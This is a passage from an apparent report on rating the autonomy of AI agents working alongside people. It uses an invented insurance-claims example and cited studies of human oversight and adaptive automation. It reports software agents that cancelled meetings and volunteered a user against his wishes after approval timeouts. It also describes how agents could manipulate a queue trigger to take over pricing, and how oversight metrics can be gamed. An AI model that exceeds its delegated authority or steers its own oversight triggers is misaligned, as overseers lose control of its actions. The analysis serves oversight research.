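An insurer could investigate one wrongly paid claim in B this way if it knew how accurate the agents and the approver each were on their own. However, the 79% describes an ideal reasoner. Nobody can see how a real approver weighed the evidence, and an approver who never opened the file contributed nothing.

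Douer and Meyer also warn that the average score is only valid while people and machines behave consistently. If the approver in B made all 20 reversals before lunch, 0.16 would be wrong for both the morning and the afternoon. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) model decisions made as conditions change. They find that automation greatly influences a person only for particular combinations of the two sensitivities. A good machine is unlikely to sway a person who is good at the task. But if that person becomes tired, the machine's influence can increase sharply, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff".

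### Random reversals and people without the last word

Nothing in the formula for Resp(Z) refers to whether a decision was right. The following scores assume, as before, that 100 of the agents' 1,000 recommendations are wrong:

| What the person does | Resp(Z) | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 |
| Approver in B | 0.16 | 100 |
| Reverses 2% at random | 0.16 | 116 |
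| Reviewer in C | 0.57 | 60 |
| Reverses 12% at random | 0.57 | 196 |
| Tosses a coin for every claim | 1 | 500 |
| Reverses everything | 0 | 900 |

The reviewer in C gets the same score as someone who reverses the same number of claims at random, although the random reviewer leaves more than three times as many wrong decisions. Someone who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. Someone who reverses every recommendation changes all 1,000 results but scores 0, because the result can always be predicted from the recommendation.

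Resp(Z) should therefore always be reported with a measure of quality, such as the share of planted errors that the person corrects. Resp(Z) would also make a poor target, because an approver whose job depended on a high score could get one by reversing a few claims at random every day. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that anyone who attributes responsibility has to consider whether members can manipulate their own share.

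The measure also fails in A, for a different reason. There, the agents' choice is itself the payment decision, so once a rater knows that choice, no uncertainty remains and the people's score is 0/0.881 = 0. People would also score 0 in any other team where the agents make the final decision. Douer and Meyer's general model allows information to pass from the person to the machine, but the formula credits the machine with everything it then does with that information.

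A rater can turn the question around and ask how much of the uncertainty about payment disappears for someone who reads the inspector's report. Statisticians call this share Theil's uncertainty coefficient. For A, it takes three steps:

1. The agents pay 700 of 1,000 claims, so the uncertainty without the report is 0.881.
2. They pay 680 of the 720 claims in which the inspector confirmed damage, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.310, and 20 of the other 280, which leaves 0.371. The average, weighted by the number of claims, is 0.72 × 0.310 + 0.28 × 0.371 = 0.327.
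3. The report removes 0.881 − 0.327 = 0.554 of the uncertainty, and 0.554/0.881 = 0.63.

So the inspector's report accounts for about 63% of the uncertainty about payment, although the inspector has no authority over it.

This 0.63 and the approver's 0.16 are calculated differently, so they don't show that the inspector has four times the influence. The approver's score is what remains after accounting for the agents, which suits people who act after them. The inspector's score is what the report accounts for by itself, which suits people who act before the agents. On the inspector's measure, the approver in B would score 1 even if they approved every claim unread, because their decision is the payment decision.

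### Altering the reports

The 0.63 is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the inspector's findings caused the agents to pay. The agents may also have the claimant's photographs, which show the same hole in the roof. If they decided from the photographs and never opened the report, their payments would still match the inspector's findings, and the score could still be 0.63.

To tell these possibilities apart, the insurer can change some reports and see whether the agents' decisions change. It could pick 200 claims at random from those with confirmed damage, copy the files, and change the finding in each copy to "no damage". The agents would decide the copied claims without affecting any claimant. Suppose they paid 189 of the originals. If they approve only 14 of the copies, the report strongly influences their decisions. If they approve 185, it has almost no influence, and the correlation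 came from something else in the file.

Random selection matters because influence can differ between claims. If the insurer altered only doubtful cases, where the agents have little other evidence, it would overestimate the influence of reports in general. Random changes also break the link between the report and the actual damage, so the agents' other evidence can't explain a difference in payments.

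In this experiment, an altered report may contradict the photographs so plainly that the agents discount it, although they would trust an ordinary report. Language models can also decide the same file differently on different days, so the insurer should run some unaltered files twice. If 6 decisions in 200 change without any alteration, 6 changes in 200 altered files are no evidence that the alterations had an effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rerunning altered systems as expensive and unstable in large language-model workflows, where one changed message can affect many later ones.

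Repeating a test on a person is even harder, because an approver who sees the same claim twice may remember it. So in B, the insurer would have to alter recommendations on different claims and compare the averages.

### Effects that pass through other members

Payment in A is a single decision at the end of a short chain. In longer work, members keep reacting to each other, and an action may matter mainly because of how someone else responds to it.

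Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure this in a simulation of a clinician and an AI system treating a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, the AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts or replaces it. The team succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

Suppose the AI system recommended treatment C, and the patient died. A natural question is whether the patient would have lived if it had recommended E. Even if the answer is yes, E may not be the better treatment. It may only have prompted the clinician to step in. To separate the two, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

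1. The AI system recommends E, and both parties respond as they naturally would.
2. The AI system recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI system recommends C and continues as in version 2, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The difference in the patient's chances between versions 3 and 2 is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. This part was often large. Even when the simulated clinician trusted the AI system quite strongly, nearly 40% of the system's most consequential alternative actions affected the patient mostly through the clinician.

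In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide an action's total effect between the team members and the patient's condition. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted ventilation at step 10. Overriding it with a drug that raises blood pressure would have given an 82% chance of success. The change in the patient's condition accounted for 54.4% of that effect, and the later actions of the clinician and the AI system accounted for 45.6%. More than half of the 45.6% came from the AI system's responses. If the clinician could not have been expected to foresee those responses, Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

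The members' separate effects don't add up to their joint effect, so dividing the joint effect between them requires a rule. In these simulations, the sum of the clinician's and the AI system's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, from game theory. Each member's share is the average change in the result when that member joins, taken over every possible order of joining. These shares always add up to the total. The Banzhaf index, used earlier for votes, gives the same answer for two members, but *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) notes that with more members its shares may not add up to the total.

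As the clinician's trust in the AI system rose, the clinician's share of the members' part fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. A nominal approver who never reversed a claim would also get zero. This agrees with Resp(Z), but the new method can also give credit to people who act before the agents, such as the inspector.

Its main weakness is that it requires knowing what people would have done. Hospital records show how a clinician responded to treatment C, but not how the same clinician would have responded to E at the same moment. Several causal models can fit the same records perfectly and give different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between them by assuming that chance pushes each variable in a consistent direction along a known order. When they assumed a wrong order in another simulation, their estimates could be far off. They also acknowledge that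 real systems often violate such assumptions, and that the calculation grows with the number of members and steps. For a team like A, an insurer would learn more from altering reports and rerunning the agents, and would need these assumptions only for the people.

### Taking the people away

Influence is how the result changes when a member contributes something different. A rater measures dependence by removing the member, rerunning the work and counting how many decisions are still right.

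For A, the insurer could take 1,000 closed claims for which auditors have established the right decision, withhold the reports and let the agents decide again. For B it needs no new run. The agents' recommendations are on file, so it can count how many would have been right if they had taken effect. With invented figures for A, and the earlier ones for B and C, the results might be:

| | People in A | Approver in B | Reviewer in C |
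|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over payment | None | Full | Full |
| Right decisions with them | 900 | 900 | 940 |
| Right decisions without them | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Fall in success | 33% | 0% | 4% |

The team loses a third of its right decisions without the people in A, even though they can't change any payments. It does equally well with or without the approver in B, who can change every payment. The reviewer in C makes a modest difference. Resp(Z) would rank the three in almost the opposite order, with 0 for the people in A, 0.16 for the approver and 0.57 for the reviewer.

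Dependence can even be negative. Someone who reversed 12% of recommendations at random would have considerable influence but would reduce the number of right decisions from 900 to 804. The students who overruled a good classifier also had influence but made the results worse.

Goodrich and colleagues call such losses interference, and show that they depend on the circumstances. They simulated swarms of robots that search for a goal and pass its location to their neighbours. In open terrain, larger swarms got a larger share of their robots to the goal. When the researchers added one obstacle for every five robots, the share fell from about a fifth in swarms of 50 to a few percent in swarms of 200, because the obstacles cut the robots off from each other. Similarly, an extra reviewer may help with simple claims but mostly cause delays with complicated ones.

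An unchanged total can also hide changes in which decisions are right. In B, the approver's 10 corrections and 10 spoiled recommendations cancel out, so 890 claims are right either way, 10 are right only with the approver, and 10 only without. If the corrected claims are for burnt-down houses and the spoiled ones are for broken windows, the approver is well worth having. Goodrich and colleagues allow for this by ranking one robot above another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in some more. In their example, one robot succeeded far more often than another but did not rank above it, because the other had reached the goal in a run where the first failed.

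### How much help the agents need

Goodrich and colleagues' fulfilment ratio directly measures the need for help. It is the share of possible courses of events that lead to success. If each claim counts as one course of events and a right decision counts as success, the agents in A have a fulfilment ratio of 600/1,000 = 0.6 without the people, and the agents in B have 0.9.

The ratio depends on more than the agents. Goodrich and colleagues simulated an unaided robot trying to cross a grid of 17 by 17 cells, with narrow gaps to pass through. When it moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time and had 40 steps, it never reached the goal in 50 runs. When it moved as intended 90% of the time, had 60 steps and used a program that gave more weight to distant rewards, it reached the goal in all 50.

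The time limit also matters for claims. If a decision counts as a success only when it comes within a day, and an inspection takes a week to arrange, agents that wait for the inspector would fail.

Goodrich and colleagues note that a person who assists a robot has less attention for other work, so losses in that work can offset what the team gains from the help. The people in A spend 1,250 hours on 1,000 claims and add 300 right decisions, or about four hours for each added right decision. That much time may be worth spending to get a claim for a house right, but too much for a bicycle.

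Feng and colleagues propose a test that turns the need for help into one of their five levels. In an assisted evaluation, the agent works on a set of tasks while a user stands by:

1. The agent first works alone. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it is at L5, where the user only observes.
2. If it fails, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on, until it reaches the threshold.
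3. The evaluators read the record of what the user did in the successful round and assign the matching level.

This can take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect and moving up or down from there.

With a threshold of 85%, the agents in B pass alone, which puts them at L5, although their design puts them at L4. This shows that they don't need the approval to reach that standard. The agents in A fail alone, with 60%. They would pass once they had the people's reports, probably at L3, since the people contribute expertise. The test therefore detects the people's effect in A, although the levels don't include a role for them.

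But the result changes with the threshold and with the person standing by. If the threshold is 92%, the agents in B fail alone. With the reviewer from C they reach 94% and pass at L4. With the approver from B they stay at 90% and fail, so the evaluators would have to try a more active user and might end up at L3 or lower. An insurer that reports a level from this test should also report the threshold and who helped. Feng and colleagues allow the standby user to be another AI agent, which would be cheaper but couldn't inspect a roof in person.

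### When two people can replace each other

Removing one member at a time can underestimate how much a team depends on its people. Suppose the interviewer in A also asks claimants about the damage, so the agents can partly make do if the inspector is away:

| Who reports to the agents | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 600 |
| Interviewer only | 700 |
| Inspector only | 880 |
| Both | 900 |

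The team makes 200 fewer right decisions without the inspector, 20 fewer without the interviewer, and 300 fewer without both. An insurer that looked only at the separate figures might think it could do without the interviewer, and miss that the interviewer adds 100 right decisions when the inspector is absent.

The Shapley value divides the 300 between the inspector and the interviewer by averaging what each adds when joining first and when joining second. The inspector adds 280 or 200, which averages 240. The interviewer adds 100 or 20, which averages 60. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the same averaging to divide rewards between two language-model agents, but cautions that contributions are difficult to measure directly in long tasks, where they may bring a benefit only much later.

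*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values for training teams of language-model agents, and says that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no marginal credit. That is true of whichever agent joins second, but Shapley values average over both orders. Two inspectors who visited the same houses and wrote identical reports would therefore each get half the credit, even though removing either one alone would not change the team's result.

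The shares also depend on who counts as a member. The calculation above assumes the agents are present and divides only what the people add. If the agents count as a third member, and the people can't decide any claims without them, the inspector's share falls from 240 to about 113 and the interviewer's from 60 to about 23. The agents get the remaining 763 or so. The people's work is the same, but in half of the orders each of them joins before the agents and adds nothing, because nobody can yet turn a report into a payment. The agents therefore get part of the credit for the inspector's findings because they hold the authority. A measure of influence or dependence was supposed to leave authority out, so the first calculation is more useful for a team like A.

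All of these figures come from rerunning 1,000 ordinary claims. They measure how much the team depended on its people in those cases, with agents that had no time to adjust. If the inspector left for good, the insurer might have the agents ask claimants for videos, and the loss could shrink. The approver in B may also be more useful in an unusual month. Someone who misses single errors might still notice if a software update made the agents refuse every claim from one town. To test that, the insurer would have to include such a failure in the rerun.

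## Rating teams whose roles shift during the work

The ratings so far are for teams in which each member keeps the same role from the first claim to the last. In many teams, roles change during the work. Agents may price claims on a busy day and leave pricing to a person on a quiet day, so a score from either day would be wrong for the other. A rater needs to know what causes the change, who can bring it about, and how much weight to give each period.

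### Adaptive automation as a loop

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine during the work. It runs as a loop:

1. The system measures something that can act as a trigger, such as the number of claims waiting.
2. A rule determines when the measurement calls for a change, for example at more than 60 claims.
3. A task passes from the person to the machine, or the other way.
4. The task goes back once a second rule allows it.

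Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five kinds of trigger: a critical event, the person's measured performance, a physiological signal such as heart rate, a model that predicts when the person will need help, and any combination of these. An event trigger works only for events the designers foresaw, and it ignores how the person is coping. Designers may also want to respond when a person has too little to do. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* warns that such periods can be as disastrous as overload because attention slips.

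Parasuraman's group tested a performance trigger on 16 young adults, who supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They also answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that changed position. In some missions they did everything by hand. In others, software started identifying the drone's targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the software started at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes.

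| | By hand | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as rated by participants (1 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive automation had the best results, but something other than the adaptation, possibly chance, must explain most of its 15-point lead over fixed automation in noticing icon changes. The software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the fixed ones, so the two conditions were nearly identical. Even if participants had noticed every icon change in the other four missions, that would have raised the average by less than 4 points. Adaptive automation's lead over fixed automation on the questions was not statistically significant.

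A rater who read only the design documents would have put these two conditions in different categories. A rater who also read the logs would have seen that the machine did almost the same work in both. The software also never gave the task back during a mission, so the experiment did not test the last step of the loop.

### Level and timing have different effects

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, separately varied how much of a task a computer took over and for how long. Participants controlled a changing situation on a screen while monitoring a second display. A computer took over part of the main task at a low, intermediate or high level of automation, for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

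The level of automation mostly determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation mostly determined how heavy the workload felt and how well people monitored the second display. Monitoring improved when the computer took over for longer.

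The effects of automation level and timing didn't simply add up. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that seems to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants. Batch processing was the best level overall, but it worked better with a different timing from the one that otherwise gave the best results.

These shifts followed a timetable, so the experiment can't show whether a good trigger would have helped more. It does give raters a reason not to multiply level by time. Doing so would give level 8 on the ten-level scale for a quarter of the day the same score as level 2 all day, even though the two could affect people quite differently.

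### Names for who makes the change

Researchers use several terms for systems with changing roles, and the main difference is who can make the change:

| Term | Who makes the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive automation | The system, by a rule | Agents take over pricing when 60 claims are waiting |
| Adaptable automation | The person | A person switches the agents on after lunch |
| Adjustable autonomy | A person or an agent, depending on the system | Agents pass an unusual claim to a person |
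| Mixed initiative | Either of them, at any time | A person can take a claim back, and agents can offer to price it |

*What to Automate* (2013) points out that an ordinary autopilot is adaptable in this sense, because the pilot can change its setting at any time. The terms overlap, and Martin and Barber report little agreement about what adjusting an agent's autonomy means. A rater should therefore record who can make each change rather than rely on the label.

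### Ask, wait and take the decision back

The Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California, ran day and night for a research group in 2000. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user as a speaker and order lunch. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) explain in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* how they taught Friday when to ask its user and when to act alone.

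The researchers' first version of Friday learned from users' earlier choices. In cases where it had learned to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. They then gave users five minutes to reply before Friday made the decision itself. This worked better at first, but one Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

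The researchers replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for a change that buys time, such as a postponement. In H(5)A, the agent asks, waits up to five minutes and then decides. In HDA, it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and eventually decides.

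To compare strategies, the agent calculates an expected utility for each:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt.

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and W(t) is the team's loss from waiting until then. If the strategy includes a postponement, the agent subtracts the loss from postponing but also counts the smaller waiting losses that follow. It then picks the strategy with the highest total.

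Suppose a person's decision is worth $60 more than the agent's, and each minute of waiting costs $2. In the Electric Elves, users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations and about an hour on a handheld device. The agent should therefore ask a user who is at a workstation, since waiting would cost about $10, but decide alone when the user is on a handheld, since waiting would cost about $120.

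In this example, the agent should never take back control of a decision. If the harm per minute of delay and the chance of an answer stay constant, the expected further wait is the same after ten minutes as at the start, so an agent that was right to ask is right to keep waiting. Taking back control makes sense when each minute of delay does more harm than the last, as happens when a meeting is due and people start to gather. Scerri and colleagues found that no strategy was best in every situation, and concluded that an agent that always used the same one would occasionally fail badly.

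The improved Friday planned ahead and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could also set their own limits. Some barred it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could stop it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agent usually made at least half of the changes on its own.

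A time limit can shift a team's decisions from people to agents without any change in the rules. Suppose the approver in arrangement B has a limited time to answer, after which the agents' recommendation takes effect. If an answer is equally likely in every minute, the agents would decide this share of the claims alone:

| Time limit | Approver at a desk (answers after 5 minutes on average) | Approver elsewhere (answers after an hour on average) |
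|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | Under 1% | 61% |

The approver has the same right to decide in all four cells. A rater who knows the time limit but not the response times could be wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

### Agents that reorganise themselves

Agents can also renegotiate among themselves who decides. In a three-ship version of the naval radar simulation, Martin and Barber compared five combinations of deciding alone, following a master and reaching a consensus. They ran each combination 200 times in each of 72 situations, which differed in whether the agents could communicate, whether they knew where the other ships were, how far apart the ships were, and which radars could interfere with which others.

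No combination was best in every situation. Three agents each deciding alone did best in 44% of situations, and a consensus of all three in 13%. A master with one follower, with the third agent working alone, also did best in 13%, and a master with two followers in 4%. The remaining 26% had no clear winner.

Martin and Barber then simulated 20 longer scenarios, each with 27 consecutive situations. In all 20, agents that switched to the most suitable combination had less interference than agents that kept any single combination throughout. They also did better than agents that switched at random, so switching alone didn't produce the benefit.

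The adaptive agents had a complete record of how every combination had performed in every situation, which few real teams would have. Martin and Barber report that simple rules gave similar results in other experiments. They expect switching to help only if situations change during normal work, but not faster than the agents can respond, and the best arrangement differs by a useful margin. They also left people out to avoid questions of safety, trust and unequal ability. An insurer has to address all three before it lets agents rearrange a team that includes people.

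An agent that decides alone half the time and works under a master the other half averages 1/2 on Barber and Martin's scale. An agent that always shares decisions equally with one other agent has the same average, even though the first agent never shares decisions equally.

### Who controls the switch

If a person on a claims team decides 50 of 1,000 claims and agents decide the rest, the agents make 95% of the decisions. That share is the same whether the agents or the person chooses which 50 claims the person decides.

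Suppose the agents would get 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong. If the agents choose which claims to hand over, they give the person the 50 they are least sure about, and 30 of these are among the 100. If the person decides all 50 correctly, 70 mistakes remain. If the person instead picks 50 claims at random, they will find about 5 of the mistakes, so about 95 remain. The team decides better when the agents choose which claims to hand over, provided that their doubts are a fairly good guide to their mistakes.

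But the person in the first version sees only the claims the agents doubted, and can't learn about the other 70 mistakes. If a software update made the agents more confident, they might pass the person 10 claims instead of 50. The person's share of decisions would then fall from 5% to 1% without anyone at the insurer deciding it should. The person who picks claims at random can at least estimate that the agents are wrong about 10% of the time, and can read more claims if that seems too high.

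An insurer could combine the two by having the agents refer 50 claims they doubt to a person, who would also read 50 chosen at random from the remaining 950. The random batch would contain about four mistakes, enough to show that the agents don't flag every mistake.

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) supports giving people a say in when automation changes, at least in a task they can still follow. Forty people without previous experience did a simulated air traffic control task, and a second task measured their workload. The computer imposed changes in automation in one trial and suggested them in the other. During the automated periods, people did better with suggestions. Clamann had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the computer helped with analysis or decisions, because a person with too much to do may notice late that they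 need help, and deciding whether to accept it is more work. The study found no evidence of this harm.

A rater can treat "choose who decides" as a separate goal on Barber and Martin's scale. The agents score 1 for it when they select the claims to pass on, and 0 when the person selects them. If the insurer has fixed the rule for selecting claims, the agents and the person both score 0 because neither chooses who decides.

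### What changes as people gain experience

Roles can also shift over months, without any trigger, as people get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks this shift among Claude Code users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user.

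Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. So a rater should count refusals and interruptions together, since someone who approves 30 actions and refuses one has changed the agent's course as often as someone who approves none and interrupts once.

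However, an interruption isn't always a correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but they also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%) or because they already had enough help to go on alone (7%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

The rate also depends on the number of turns. A user who interrupts 5% of 40 turns does so twice, while one who interrupts 9% of 20 longer turns has a higher rate but interrupts slightly less, 1.8 times on average. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

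The agent also initiates some of the role shifts. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic describes this as the agent limiting its own autonomy, but concedes in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency. Both descriptions fit, because the agent hands a decision to the user but chooses when to do so. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

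Some of the shift towards automatic approval came from the product's settings. When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and users had to change a setting to avoid it. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with an automated check instead of approval prompts, unless the user had chosen otherwise. A new user can now start with fewer manual approvals than an experienced user gave before the change. A rater comparing the two periods could easily mistake the new default for growing trust.

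The new arrangement is itself an adaptive loop. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user therefore resumes approving actions after the agent has repeatedly attempted things the check didn't allow, which could be a difficult time to start paying attention.

Anthropic's data also show that a rating can depend heavily on which periods the rater counts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Over roughly the same time, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A rater would therefore report stable autonomy based on typical turns, but a near doubling based on the longest ones.

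### Agents that set prices only when the queue is long

In a variant of arrangement A, a third person, the estimator, normally sets the prices. The agents take over pricing when more than 60 claims are waiting and hand it back when fewer than 20 are left. If they handed it back at 60 instead, pricing could pass back and forth every few minutes.

The insurer wrote the rule, but the agents can influence when the switch happens because they also screen claims for fraud before pricing. If they release screened claims in batches of 80, every batch takes the queue past 60, and the agents end up setting most of the prices, even if nobody intends this. A rater should therefore check whether the agents can affect the trigger as well as who wrote the rule.

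Suppose the estimator prices 10 claims an hour, at $3,000 on average, and the agents price 70 an hour. Here are three possible 40-hour weeks:

| | Brief rush | Many small claims | Storm damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in which agents set prices | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Claims priced by agents | 28 of 424 | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Agents' average price | $1,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Agents' share of the time | 1% | 25% | 25% |
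| Agents' share of the money | 2% | 44% | 88% |
| Highest score reached for pricing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The highest score is the same in all three weeks because the agents had full authority over prices at some point in each. This score is useful for deciding what safeguards the agents need, since they can do as much damage per claim in a brief rush as in a long one. But it doesn't show whether a team used its agents for 24 minutes or relied on them for ten hours.

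The share of time shows who would probably be setting prices at a random moment. It makes the agents look unimportant in the storm week, even though the prices they set account for 88% of the money, because they work faster than the estimator. If they worked twice as fast, they would clear the queue sooner and their share of the time would shrink further.

The share of the money is a better measure of how much depends on the agents' decisions, because it is the only one of the three that distinguishes the storm from the week of small claims. A rater who uses it should still report the highest score as well, since the share can be low even when the agents had full authority for a short period.

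The insurer also needs to weight claims by an amount that the agents can't change. If the agents had priced every storm claim at half the amount, their share would have fallen from 88% to 78%, and the insurer would have rated them less autonomous because they set lower prices. Weighting each claim by the amount the claimant asked for would avoid this.

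## Combining the measures into one rating

An insurer that measures authority, deference, influence, dependence and control of role changes gets five results for each team, and these can easily indicate different levels of autonomy. Whether to combine them depends on the rating's purpose. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts companies' own AI agents into risk tiers and uses Feng and colleagues' five user roles to measure autonomy. Assigning a tier requires a single level of autonomy, but a manager who wants to know why a team approves bad claims would learn more from the separate results.

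### Four choices to make first

Before combining anything, a rater has to choose:

1. The unit. Does the score describe the agents or the whole team, and who belongs to the team?
2. The goals. Which decisions count, and which of them are high-stakes?
3. The evidence. Which records and tests will the rater accept for each dimension?
4. The form. Will the result be a profile, with one score per dimension, or a single number?

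The order matters because each choice limits the later ones. For instance, if the unit is the whole team, the approver's reversals in B don't count as interventions. Making all four choices before seeing any scores also helps, since a rater who picks the goals afterwards can pick the ones that suit the insurer.

Even experts find the first choice, where to draw the system's boundary, difficult. In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) asked 16 researchers and practitioners to try out a classification scheme for AI systems. One asked whether the user of a clinical decision-support tool is part of the system, and Porter and colleagues could only reply that drawing the boundary takes judgement.

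The insurer's rules and the agents' software settings are a good guide to authority and to who can change roles. Measuring the other three dimensions takes planted errors, altered reports and reruns, because the rules and settings are poor evidence for them.

### What existing schemes would record

Several published schemes already give an AI system more than one score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four, each from 0 to 5:

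- Autonomy: how far the agent can act without direction from its principal, usually the person or group it works for.
- Efficacy: how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity: how many subgoals it can plan and balance.
- Generality: how wide a range of tasks it can do.

A single autonomy level would hide the difference in efficacy between the Go program AlphaGo and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools). Both get 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, since it can't affect anything beyond a game, while Claude gets 3.

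A mixed team is hard to rate when it is unclear who counts as the principal. At level 3, an agent relies on its principal for critical determinations. The agents in A rely on the inspector for these but work for the insurer, so they would get 3 if the rater counted the inspector as part of the principal, and probably 4 otherwise. The efficacy score has a different problem because it is lower for agents that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. The approver in B would therefore lower it even if they approved every claim unread.

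Porter and colleagues criticise this scheme for combining freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight in one dimension. Their own scheme charts eight dimensions, each on its own axis, and separates these two. That would suit B, where a person sees every claim but changes few. However, they rate a system as its designers intend it to operate, so B and C would get the same chart.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a single-level scale by Morris and colleagues that does have a level that fits the inspector. At level 4, the AI drives the interaction while the person gives guidance and feedback or performs subtasks. But the same level would also cover a person who guides the agents and never performs a subtask.

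Hrabia, Masuch and Albayrak (2015), in *A Metrics Framework for Quantifying Autonomy in Complex Systems*, pay more attention to relations with others. They score capabilities such as planning, learning and decision-making, and adjust each score for the help and the restrictions that come from outside:

score = capability × weight × *R* × (1 − *I*).

*R* is the reliability of whoever the system delegates work to, and *I* is how much others restrict the capability. In the paper's example, two robots sort rubbish. One sends its pictures to a web service that recognises objects with 80% accuracy, so *R* = 0.8. The other needs a person to validate its recognitions 20% of the time, so *I* = 0.2. Each robot loses a fifth of its score for that capability.

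If the agents in A delegate inspections to someone who is right 95% of the time, they lose 5% of their score. With a perfect inspector they would lose nothing, even though they still couldn't price a claim without the inspector, so *R* doesn't measure dependence. In B, the approver must validate every decision, which suggests *I* = 1 and a score of 0 for decision-making. But Hrabia and colleagues also let raters estimate *I* from how often others influence the system. If only reversals count as influence, *I* is 0.02 and the agents keep 98% of their score.

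The adjusted scores add up to a total between 0 and 1, though Hrabia and colleagues recommend comparing the separate scores in most cases. Pittman (2024) notes in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* that Hrabia and colleagues don't say which level a given total corresponds to on any autonomy scale.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for AI agents, by reading their code without running the agents. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions the agents can take, the environment they run in, how they interact, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they do. They judge whether agents consult a person mainly from a setting that makes agents ask for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop,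 or never. Seven of the ten applications they rated were in the "never" group.

This method is cheap and safe, and it would show a rater two important facts about a claims team: the setting that makes the agents in B wait for approval, and the rule that gives them pricing when 60 claims are waiting. But B and C could run on identical code, and then a rater couldn't tell them apart this way. If the inspector's reports in A arrived through a database, the agents would look as if they never consulted anyone. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assess the competence of the people in the loop, and they warn that an agent that consults a person may be running many others that don't.

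### A profile for the three arrangements

None of these schemes covers all five dimensions, so the profile below is new. Nobody has tested it on a real team, and its figures come from the invented claims example. It rates the agents as one party, with deciding payment as the goal. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more autonomy for the agents.

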